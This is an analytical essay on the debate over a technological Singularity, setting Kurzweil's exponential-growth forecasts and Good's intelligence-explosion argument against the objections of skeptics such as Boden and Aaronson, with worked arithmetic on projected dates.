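# Will there be a technological Singularity? Believers, skeptics and the burden of proof

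## What the two camps claim

The technological Singularity is a proposed point when machines become more intelligent than humans and then improve themselves beyond human control or prediction. Some computer scientists, futurists and science-fiction writers have predicted when it will happen, usually within a few decades of the time of writing. Others who know the field just as well do not expect it to happen.

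Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, named the two camps in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (Oxford University Press, 2016). Her "S-believers" hold that advances in AI make the Singularity inevitable, and most of them expect it well before 2100. Her "S-skeptics", who include Boden herself, do not expect it, least of all in the foreseeable future.

In the last chapter of the book, Boden complains that believers ignore the limits of current AI because they hold a "trump card", the argument that technology advances exponentially and so today's limits are no guide to tomorrow's machines. Believers sometimes allow that "by the end of the century" may be unrealistic, but they insist that "never" is a long time. Boden agrees, and she accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the whole range of intellectual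 tasks, is possible in principle. She also admits that she has no knock-down argument against the Singularity. She still sides with the skeptics because the AI of her day was so far from general intelligence. After these concessions, it is no longer obvious what the two camps disagree about.

The labels "believer" and "skeptic" come from Boden, a skeptic, and are convenient as long as nobody reads an argument into them. "Believer" is not neutral, because it makes the forecast sound like a matter of faith. Other critics have made the same comparison. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who rejects both positions, divided the parties in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) into a "Church of Singularitarians" and a "Church of AItheists". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, mentions critics who treat the whole idea as religious or mock it as the "rapture of the nerds". In Dvorsky and Naam's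 *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, George Dvorsky takes "great exception" to an article that had called the Singularity a faith-based initiative. His objection is fair, at least for the more careful believers. Someone who gives a range of years and says a date outside it would be surprising is making an ordinary forecast, though it may be a bad one. "Skeptic" is a kinder label because it suggests someone who is waiting for evidence, though some skeptics predict that the Singularity will never happen.

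### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* recalls a conversation, held some time before von Neumann's death in February 1957, about the accelerating progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The obituary gives only this one sentence on the subject, in Ulam's wording, with no mention of thinking machines or a date. Eden therefore overstates the evidence when he writes that von Neumann forecast the arrival of a singularity. The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a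 machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the year 2000.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first printed use, in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, and it compares the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*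 (1993), Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, while he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can and 2045 for the Singularity.

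### What would count as a Singularity

So many people have used the word that it now has several meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three of them in *The Singularity* (2010), which is still the most careful statement of the believers' argument. Used loosely, the term means any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and used strictly, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers's own "core" sense is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

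The strict sense sounds absurd, but a short calculation lies behind it. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves AI systems running on the newest processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

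2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

An infinite number of doublings in speed fits into four years. Chalmers credits this "speed explosion" argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a short version in 1996. It is independent of Good's argument, because a faster mind need not be a more intelligent one. Physics limits how fast anything can compute, so the doublings would have to stop at some point. Chalmers replies that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, so machines could still become much faster than people before reaching them.

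For the core sense, he defined three levels of AI. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human being, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The lowest level is roughly AGI, and the highest is what most writers now call artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability across all tasks. The argument then has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will be AI+; if there is AI+, there will be AI++. A skeptic can reject any of them. Boden rejects the first, since she does not expect AGI. Somebody else might expect AGI within ten years but think that each improvement after it will be harder to find than the last, so that no explosion follows. That person forecasts AGI but is not an S-believer.

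What can count as evidence also depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing the transition as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His claim is at least arguable in the loose sense, but in the core sense it would require machines that are better than people at designing machines, and successors that are better still.

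Accounts of the Singularity also differ on who becomes superintelligent. Vinge listed four routes, and only one was a computer that "wakes up" on its own. The others were large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biology. Kurzweil predicts that in 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the technology they have built. Eden complains that journalists and even critics constantly confuse the machine version with the human-enhancement version, although many people dread the first and look forward to the second. Boden disputes the machine version.

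Believers also disagree about whether a Singularity would be desirable. Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he also made it a condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it perhaps not the worst. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits and the end of the human race among the potential dangers. These hopes and fears don't change how likely the event is, but people bring them into the argument about likelihood anyway. When an interviewer asked when intelligent machines would take over the planet, Boden (2018), in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, answered that they would not, because they will not be intelligent enough and will not want to. Only the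 first reason is grounds for doubting the Singularity, while the second is a reason not to fear it.

### Five claims in one dispute

With the core sense fixed, there are still five different things that people assert or deny when they argue about the Singularity.

| Claim | What follows from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible in principle | None of the other four | Whether anyone will build it, and when |
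| The Singularity will happen eventually | AGI is possible in principle; "never" is false | Whether it comes before or after 2100 |
| The Singularity will happen by 2100 | It will happen eventually; AGI is possible in principle | Only the year |
| The Singularity will not happen by 2100 | "By 2100" is false | Whether it comes later or never; whether AGI is possible |
| The Singularity will never happen | It will not happen by 2100 | Whether AGI is possible in principle |

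"Possible in principle" means that no law of nature, logic or mathematics rules something out, regardless of the resources or time required. It is the weakest claim in the table, and Boden concedes it immediately. If it were false, "never" would follow, but its truth doesn't settle any of the other claims.

"By 2100" and "not by 2100" contradict each other, so exactly one of them is right, and the same goes for "eventually" and "never". But the two camps often choose claims from different pairs. A believer who says "eventually" and a skeptic who says "not by 2100" can both be right, because the Singularity might come in 2300. Many people hold both views. BioEdge (2025) describes a survey in which about 25 percent of respondents thought that superintelligence would never arrive, while 92 percent put it beyond the foreseeable horizon. "Centuries most likely. But not never," one respondent wrote.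 Boden's labels don't make clear whether that person is a believer or a skeptic.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the Singularity a 30 percent chance of happening by 2100 and an 80 percent chance of ever happening. That leaves a 70 percent chance that it won't happen by 2100, made up of 50 percent for a later date and 20 percent for never. She could consistently bet with Boden about this century and against anyone who says "never". She would be inconsistent only if she rated "by 2100" as more likely than "eventually".

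Going from "possible" to "eventually" takes an extra premise, which Vinge supplied: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a good argument that people won't decide to stop, but it doesn't rule out that they will try to build AGI and fail. Vinge himself described how that could happen. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers suppose, so that the hardware of the early 1990s fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers might then find that they cannot automate the design work that keeps hardware improving, and hardware progress would level off. AGI would still be consistent with the laws of nature, but nobody would ever build it. So the "can" in Vinge's claim has to mean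 much more than "possible in principle". He continued to take failure seriously. His list of his own writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

Chalmers is more guarded and does not fit Boden's definition of a believer, since he never says "inevitable". He concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war that permanently ended computer science would therefore disprove an unconditional "eventually" but not his conclusion. He allows centuries for human-level AI, although he puts the chance of getting it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. That estimate does not cover the intelligence explosion that would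 follow.

Boden's position is also less clear than her label suggests. In a June 2016 Oxford University Press interview, *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she said that AI could equal human intelligence in principle but in practice "probably won't". She gave no date, and she called the Singularity "nonsense". *An artificial threat?* (2016), a review in Physics World that autumn, took the book to mean that the Singularity will effectively never happen. The book is more cautious than the interview or the review, because in it she concedes that the skeptics may be wrong. She seems to accept the possibility in principle, reject "by 2100", and think "never" more likely than not, without claiming she can prove it.

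The believer's last move in Boden's exchange therefore seems weaker than it sounds. He begins with "by 2100" and falls back on "eventually", but his trump card, exponential advance, is a claim about speed, so if it supports anything, it supports early dates. "Eventually" relies on how much time remains, which would be the same if technology advanced slowly. "Never is a long time" is a fair answer to a skeptic who is certain that the Singularity will never come. Boden is not certain, and a skeptic who says only "not by 2100" can accept that answer.

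## The believers' case from exponential technological advance

The trump card that Boden complained of is a chain of claims about technology, and Ray Kurzweil has spelled it out more fully than anyone else. In outline it runs:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles at regular intervals, and the intervals are getting shorter.
2. Every computing technology levels off in the end, but another takes over, so the growth continues.
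3. A cheap computer will therefore match the raw capacity of the human brain at a date that anyone can calculate.
4. Brain science and software improve exponentially too, so the programs for AGI arrive not long after the hardware.
5. Machines with human abilities and electronic speed then redesign themselves, and ASI follows.

Kurzweil has a century of data on the price of computing, but much less on software and brain science, which determine when he expects AGI.

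### The law of accelerating returns

Most people know exponential growth in computing as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) treats Moore's law as part of a longer trend. He plotted 49 famous computing devices from the previous hundred years on one graph and found that the acceleration began long before the chip. Electromechanical calculators came first, then relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits. He calls each of these a paradigm and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

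In his account, a paradigm improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. On a graph this makes an S-curve. As one S-curve flattens, companies have a strong incentive to look for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve that rises faster and higher. If, to use invented numbers, each paradigm lasted twenty years and improved performance a thousandfold, five in a row would improve it by a factor of 10¹⁵ in a century. Each slowdown would look like only a ripple on the long-term curve.

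The real figures are not far off. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange with the philosopher and transhumanist More, Kurzweil gives a formula he fitted to his data. According to the formula, $1,000 bought about 10⁻⁵ calculations per second in 1900, or roughly one a day, and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000, an increase of about 48 doublings.

Why should a successor always turn up? Kurzweil's answer is feedback. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while their successors use computers to design computers. He calls the resulting growth the law of accelerating returns, and in the exchange with More he put it into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With a and b as constants:

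V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster. Substituting for V gives dW/dt = abW, and a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more useful. Now the growth rate itself rises, and the doubling time shrinks. He reads this off his data as well: computing per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. (The solution that he printed for this case does not follow from his equations, since its exponent grows only as the square of time. The curve that he fitted to the data does have the right form.)

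The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil that the equations were too pessimistic. If one discovery halves the computation that a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they increase effective computing power fourfold, so computing power (V) should grow exponentially with knowledge (W). With V = e^W in the second equation, both quantities become infinite at a finite date. Moravec conceded that this formula overstated the growth, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but they found that even V = W² produces an infinity. Kurzweil assumes that the real process stops short of that, so his Singularity is a very steep curve without a break in it.

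These equations describe what accelerating returns would look like if they existed. They assume that b is constant, so a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries become harder to make, b falls, and if it falls in inverse proportion to W, knowledge grows linearly. The price record is the only evidence that favors Kurzweil's assumption of a constant b over this alternative, and skeptics doubt that it can justify a forty-year forecast.

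Kurzweil answers the objection that nobody can predict technology by comparing technological progress to a gas. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he accepts that nobody can predict which company, product or technical standard will win, just as a physicist cannot predict the path of one molecule but can predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very well. In the exchange with More, he added that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had left the underlying trends almost untouched. This is a reasonable defence of short extrapolations, but the comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, and there is no similar derivation of the price of computing from the behaviour of engineers.

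### How much computing the brain does

To predict when computers will match the brain, Kurzweil scales up estimates of the computing power of small brain regions. Moravec calculated that the image-processing part of the retina detects edges and movements ten million times per second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That comes to a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than this part of the retina, so scaling by weight gives about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An estimate from models of the auditory system also gives about 10¹⁴, and one from a simulation of the cerebellum gives about 10¹⁵. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be safe.

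The estimates agree fairly well, but they all assume that the rest of the brain works at about the same rate as the parts researchers understand best. Kurzweil also aims to reproduce only the brain's functions. He estimates that copying a particular person's brain neuron by neuron would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more.

With the brain at 10¹⁶, his projections for $1,000 worth of computing look like this:

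| Date | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Equivalent in human brains | Doublings since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | More than 10⁹ | One ten-millionth of a brain | |
| About 2020 | 10¹⁶ | 1 | About 23 |
| 2030 | About 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | About 10 |
| Mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 10 billion | About 23 |

The last row covers the whole human race, which Kurzweil rounds to ten billion people. The dates do not lie on one smooth curve. His ordinary projection reached 10¹⁶ in 2025, but he moved that date up to 2020 by counting specialised chips and the idle time of computers on the Internet.

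### How he gets to 2029

Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI depends on how long the software will take to develop. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, so if hardware were enough, a well-funded laboratory could have had AGI nearly two decades before 2029. He expects to get the software by studying the brain.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) says that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year and that scientists had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then need a few years to turn the models into a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. Such a machine would therefore arrive by the end of the 2020s, and elsewhere he names 2029.

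If "several hundred" means 400, going from 25 modeled regions in 2005 to 400 in 2025 takes four doublings, or one every five years. That is slow compared with Kurzweil's other curves, so the forecast isn't obviously absurd. But the number of regions with a model is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the way they work together, and better scans alone don't provide that understanding.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds the same gap in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, its step-by-step reconstruction of Kurzweil's argument. Kurzweil argues that software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with progress in hardware, so the reader cannot tell whether the software will be ready in time.

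He had given one such figure three years earlier, in the exchange with More, when he estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years, compared with one year for hardware. His example was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2002, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. But a six-year doubling time makes programmers only sixteen times more productive between 2005 and 2029, while hardware improves by a factor of billions. Kurzweil's date for AGI therefore relies much more on brain science than on better programming.

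### How he gets to 2045

Kurzweil does not count the arrival of AGI as the Singularity. For that he compares all the computing power that the world makes in a year with all the human brains on Earth. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion lots of $1,000. In the early 2030s, counting ordinary computers only, each lot buys about 10¹⁷:

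10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶

So each year's new machines equal the human race. By the mid-2040s each lot buys 10²⁶:

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵

This is a billion times the capacity of the human race, and on that ground he sets the date at 2045.

Kurzweil's multiplication is correct, but his choice of a billion as the threshold does not follow from it. He says that the machines of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why adding machine intelligence equal to all of humanity's every year would fail to transform the world while adding a billion times as much would succeed. By the same reasoning, a factor of a thousand or a million would have given a date in the 2030s or around 2040. AI Impacts also notes that he counts the hardware made in a year rather than the total in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

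Kurzweil's earlier forecasts also suggest that 2045 did not come from the calculation. In February 2002 he had already told More that he expected the Singularity around 2045. At that time he used a brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 of computing to match one brain in 2023 and the whole human race in 2049. In his 2005 book he moved both dates several years earlier but kept the Singularity at 2045.

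### If the brain estimate is wrong

Kurzweil argues that it would hardly matter if he underestimates the brain, as critics often say he does. Suppose the brain does a thousand times more computing than he thinks. Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, so at one doubling a year computers would match the brain ten years later than he predicts. Kurzweil himself gives a delay of about eight years, because he expects the doublings to come faster over time. He puts the delay at about fifteen years if his estimate is too low by a factor of a million, and about twenty-one years if it is too low by a factor of a billion.

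The most persuasive part of the case is simple arithmetic. Under exponential growth, even an enormous error in estimating the capability a Singularity requires shifts the predicted date only modestly. If skeptics accept the trend, the brain's complexity alone isn't enough to show that a Singularity predicted for 2045 won't happen by 2100.

A mistake about the speed of doubling would shift the date far more. Getting from the personal computers of 2005 to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes about 56 doublings. To fit them into forty years, computing power has to double every eight and a half months on average. If the doubling time stayed at one year, computers would reach that level around 2061, and if it stayed at two years, around 2118. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, not just exponential growth to continue.

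### Why believers discount today's limits

Kurzweil thinks skeptics' lists of what current AI cannot do mislead people, because people extrapolate in straight lines. Any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so even experts project the current pace of change forward. Kurzweil (2001) adds a historical explanation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*: for most of history the future did resemble the past, because exponential trends were still too flat for anyone to notice. According to Fortune, he told a conference audience that yearly doubling means a thousandfold increase in ten years, and that scientists miss this.

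Kurzweil illustrates the mistake with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, which is enough to take them from just under 1 percent of the lake to all of it.

His real examples have the same form. In 1990, after a year's work, biochemists had transcribed one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted they could finish the job in fifteen years. But if output doubles every year, the total passes 10,000 times the first year's work in the fourteenth year. In the mid-1980s the Internet had tens of thousands of nodes, but the number doubled every year, so it would have tens of millions ten years later.

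Kurzweil extends the argument from particular technologies to progress as a whole. He takes fifteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, from authors such as Carl Sagan and reference works such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and finds that the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. The first complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles every ten years adds up to nearer 15,000, but the difference does not change his point. The argument is weak because a "year of progress", unlike the price of a computer, depends on which events people choose as milestones, and people remember recent events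 better.

He also warns against the opposite error of expecting an exponential trend to deliver everything at once. Investors priced shares this way during the Internet bubble of 1997 to 2000. The prices were wrong, but Internet use grew smoothly through the boom and the crash.

Kurzweil's examples show that if an ability grows by doubling, a machine's present distance from human ability is a poor guide to when it will catch up. The owner of the lake could count the pads and knew the size of the lake, but common sense and scientific judgement have no agreed unit, so nobody can say whether AI in a given year covers 1 percent of the lake or a millionth of it. It is also unclear whether these abilities double when the hardware does. The examples therefore refute skeptics who treat today's limits as permanent, but not those who ask what exactly is doubling.

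### Good's argument from feedback

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on these curves. The explosion needs only one ultraintelligent machine to start it, whether engineers built that machine in 1990 or in 2190, and even if Moore's law had ended long before. A skeptic who rejects everything Kurzweil says about trends therefore still has to answer Good's argument.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. If the first machine scores 100 for its ability to design machines, and every machine improves on the last by 10 percent, the fiftieth successor scores about 11,700. But if the first improvement is worth 10 points and each later one is worth half the one before, the scores go 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never pass 120. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but only the first case is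 an explosion. He needs the further premise that improvements do not shrink too quickly, and he does not argue for it. Nobody has yet observed a machine of the kind he describes, so there is no direct evidence either way.

Kurzweil ends his argument with Good's loop, which he uses to answer the obvious objection that technological change can't accelerate forever because people will eventually be unable to keep up. He agrees that people will fall behind but says machines will keep up, because they switch signals millions of times faster than neurons, copy knowledge to one another almost immediately and have access to their own source code. He asks the reader to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and working a thousand times faster. For them a calendar year would be like a millennium, and one of the first things they would invent is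 a way to become even more intelligent.

### Vinge's argument without a method

Vernor Vinge's version lies between the other two. Like Good, he relies on feedback, but he does not commit himself to a machine as the starting point. In a passage of his 1993 paper that Kurzweil reprints, he argues from evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes on living creatures. People can imagine the results of their actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals. These minds would also drive further progress, creating their own successors on a still shorter timescale.

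The believers' case does not depend on which of Vinge's four routes leads to superhuman intelligence, because only one has to succeed. If each had a one in five chance of succeeding this century and the four were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 59 percent. Having several routes raises the odds by less than this suggests, because every route except biology uses computers and would suffer if hardware stopped improving. Having several routes also makes the prediction hard to test before its deadline, since the failure of any one leaves the others open.

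Vinge argues that a ban would fail because of competition. Even governments, armies and companies that would prefer a general halt have a motive to continue, because each knows that a single rival could break it. Kurzweil adds that a ban would drive the work underground and make it hard for responsible scientists to get the tools to defend against its dangers.

Not every believer in a Singularity thinks it is inevitable. Max More thought it highly likely, but he said that a terrorist attack with an infectious weapon could set civilisation back for a long time. He also expected the slower parts of technology and human life to hold back faster ones such as computer hardware. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting each new technology more quickly than the last. More refused to name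 a year, but he gave a range from 2020 to 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

### What Kurzweil kept and changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to The New Republic's review, *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he is more confident than before and says the long march towards the Singularity has become a sprint. He now thinks his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 was too cautious, since an AI of 2024 already had to appear less capable than it was to seem human.

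According to the review, computing power grew 20 quadrillion-fold in 80 years, which is about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months on average. That is only half the speed that Kurzweil's route from 2005 to 2045 requires, but it does not contradict him, because his theory allows for slower doubling in the early decades. The final leap he predicts also looks smaller than it did. In 2005 he wrote of machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and in 2024 of people extending their minds "many millions-fold". The two phrases measure different things, so he may not have lowered his prediction.

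The bigger change is in how Kurzweil expects machines to reach AGI. In 2005 he expected the software to come from models of the whole brain, which would be complete by the mid-2020s. In the 2024 book, as The New Republic describes it, machine-learning systems improve themselves by designing ever more powerful neural networks, and progress speeds up once people are no longer involved. He still includes brain emulation in his plan for merging people with machines, but he now writes that it will take research over the next two decades to find out how detailed an emulation has to be. If AGI does arrive by 2029 without a working model of the brain, his date will have been right even though the reason he gave for it was mostly wrong.

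## The skeptics' case against expecting a Singularity

Kurzweil can calculate when a cheap computer will match his estimate of the brain's capacity, but he has to assume that brain science will lead to the software. Most skeptics dispute that assumption. Margaret Boden, Scott Aaronson and Toby Walsh all accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, so their case doesn't depend on philosophers' claimed proofs that it is impossible.

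This kind of skepticism comes in three strengths. The mildest is that the Singularity will come much later than believers think. In his debate with Dvorsky, the science fiction writer and futurist Ramez Naam was "100%" sure that people could in principle create smarter-than-human machines, but he thought it far harder and further away than enthusiasts suppose. The second is that nobody can know the date, because no trend leads reliably to human-level AI. Aaronson argued this in 2008, though he also guessed at centuries or millennia. The strongest is that the Singularity will probably never happen. Boden held this view because she doubted that anyone would build AGI. Walsh shared it in 2016, even though he expected superhuman machines around the middle of the century.

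These doubts are hard to combine, because someone who says the date is unknowable has no grounds for confidence that it is far away. Aaronson later ran into this difficulty.

### Why faster computers would not be enough

In a 2016 interview with Oxford University Press, Boden said that hugely increased computer power "will certainly come" but that AI also needs powerful ideas. In her book of the same year, she identifies the missing ideas as virtual machines, the information-processing systems that programs create on physical computers. Someone using a word processor, for example, moves paragraphs and corrects spelling, although the chip underneath only switches voltages. A chip a thousand times faster would run the same word processor faster but would not turn it into a chess program. Boden regards the mind as a set of virtual machines running on the brain, and somebody has to work out how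 they are organised before a computer can run them.

Kurzweil could agree with all of this, since he allowed almost two decades between the first adequate supercomputers and AGI. He and Boden disagree about how hard the remaining work is. Boden told the interviewer that truly human-level AI would need "a complete theoretical understanding of all aspects of human psychology", and psychologists have nothing of the kind. But evolution produced human intelligence without any such theory, so not every process that produces a mind needs one. Engineers might find the right organisation by trial and error, or by training a system on examples, without understanding the result. Boden's weaker claim, that AGI requires new ideas as well as new chips, is easier to defend but less informative about the date.

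She also describes what the AI of her day lacked. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s wanted a single system that could see, speak, learn, create and move, and use these abilities together on any problem. Most of their successors gave up and built specialised programs, which she thinks lack a human sense of relevance. Her example in 2018 was David Beckham's 1996 goal from inside his own half. A program could already write a football match report, but Boden did not think any system could see what was special about that goal or find the language to describe it. The rules of football don't make such a goal more remarkable than a tap-in. Spectators know it is remarkable because they know what players usually attempt and what a crowd expects.

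Social and emotional intelligence is another gap. Boden saw emotions as partly feelings and partly a way to schedule action when goals compete. The best computer model she could name was MINDER, a program that simulates a nursemaid with several babies to feed, watch and rescue from ditches. The nursemaid has only two hands, so the program must separate urgent goals from those that can wait, and return to interrupted tasks later. MINDER covers some aspects of one emotion, anxiety. Boden thought most other models were shallower, but that the scheduling side of emotion could in principle be modelled.

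Boden uses the worm *C. elegans* to argue against the idea that engineers could skip the psychology and copy a brain neuron by neuron. Biologists have long had a map of how the worm's 302 neurons connect, but the map does not show what the neurons compute, how strongly one affects another, or what the signals do for the worm. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, nearly 300 million times as many. The example is a good argument against expecting better scans to explain the brain. It is less decisive against emulation, because an accurate enough copy would work whether or not anyone understood it. To rule out emulation, Boden has to argue that people cannot tell which details to copy until they know what the neurons are doing. The worm supports that claim too, since after decades with the map, researchers had not produced a simulation that does everything the animal does.

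The arguments so far are reasons to expect AGI late. Boden adds an argument about funding and concludes that it will probably never arrive, because the project is "too difficult, and also too expensive". Presumably she means that specialised programs already diagnose diseases and search legal precedents, so a funder who wants useful results has little reason to pay for an integrated mind. A hard problem that nobody funds can stay unsolved indefinitely. Her pessimism therefore depends on a forecast about investors, which is at least as uncertain as a forecast about science.

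Boden's last step is that ASI needs AGI first, so whoever doubts AGI must also doubt the Singularity. Dvorsky disagrees. He imagines a growing population of powerful but narrow expert systems, some with the goal of improving themselves or designing a better AI, and sees no need for human-like general reasoning or a reverse-engineered brain. Boden is right by the usual definition of ASI, because a system cannot far exceed people across the whole range of tasks without at least matching them. But Dvorsky has found a gap in her argument. I. J. Good's loop needs a machine that is good at designing machines, and a narrow system with that skill might start the loop and arrive at general intelligence later. To rule this out, Boden would have to show that no system can be good at designing minds without being good at most other things, which is plausible but which she did not prove.

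Boden's other reason for calm was that machines will not want to take over. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, given that June, she said a fundamental difference between AI systems and human beings is that computers can't care. Conscious Entities' blog post *Meh bots* (2018) agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motivation, but found no convincing account in the lecture of why computers could never have it. Even if they can't, people can supply the motive, as when an engineer tells a machine to design a better one. Boden was still a skeptic that autumn, when she complained of at least half a dozen waves of hype in fifty years. She died in 2025 at 88, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025).

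### Why nobody could name a date

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, disagreed with Kurzweil about the timetable for the Singularity. Unlike some people who dismiss the idea, he did not find it repellent. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to free the world from loneliness, disease and death. He saw nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and he thought that machines that asked for rights with originality, humor and wit should get them.

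Aaronson's main reason comes from mathematics. Computer scientists do not know whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. They can state the question precisely but have no idea how to answer it, and they are also stuck on much easier questions that probably come first. This taught Aaronson to distrust estimates of how long a hard problem will take. Before mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, even the greatest of them could say nothing useful about how far away a proof was. Aaronson thought human-level AI was the same sort of problem, with many easier ones to solve first.

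At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, and he finished the user interface but got stuck on the subroutine that had to understand the question. As a student he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and worked on machine learning at Berkeley. The progress in AI impressed him, but he rejected the idea that a field must either be failing or be on track to reach its final goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he expected it to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that the Singularity would come even by 2300.

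Aaronson's other reasons are weaker grounds for a late date. One is that smart people were already worrying about the Singularity, so he could work on something else. Another is that the longer a goal takes to reach, the more likely someone is to discover that it was the wrong goal. He also cites the Doomsday Argument, which treats each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If trillions of people are still to come, it is surprising for us to be among the first hundred billion or so, and less surprising if history is nearly over. If sound, this argument is a reason to doubt a long and happy future rather than intelligent machines. Michael Vassar made a similar point in the comments, arguing that powerful new technologies are among the few things that could cause human extinction, so the Doomsday Argument should make Aaronson take them more seriously.

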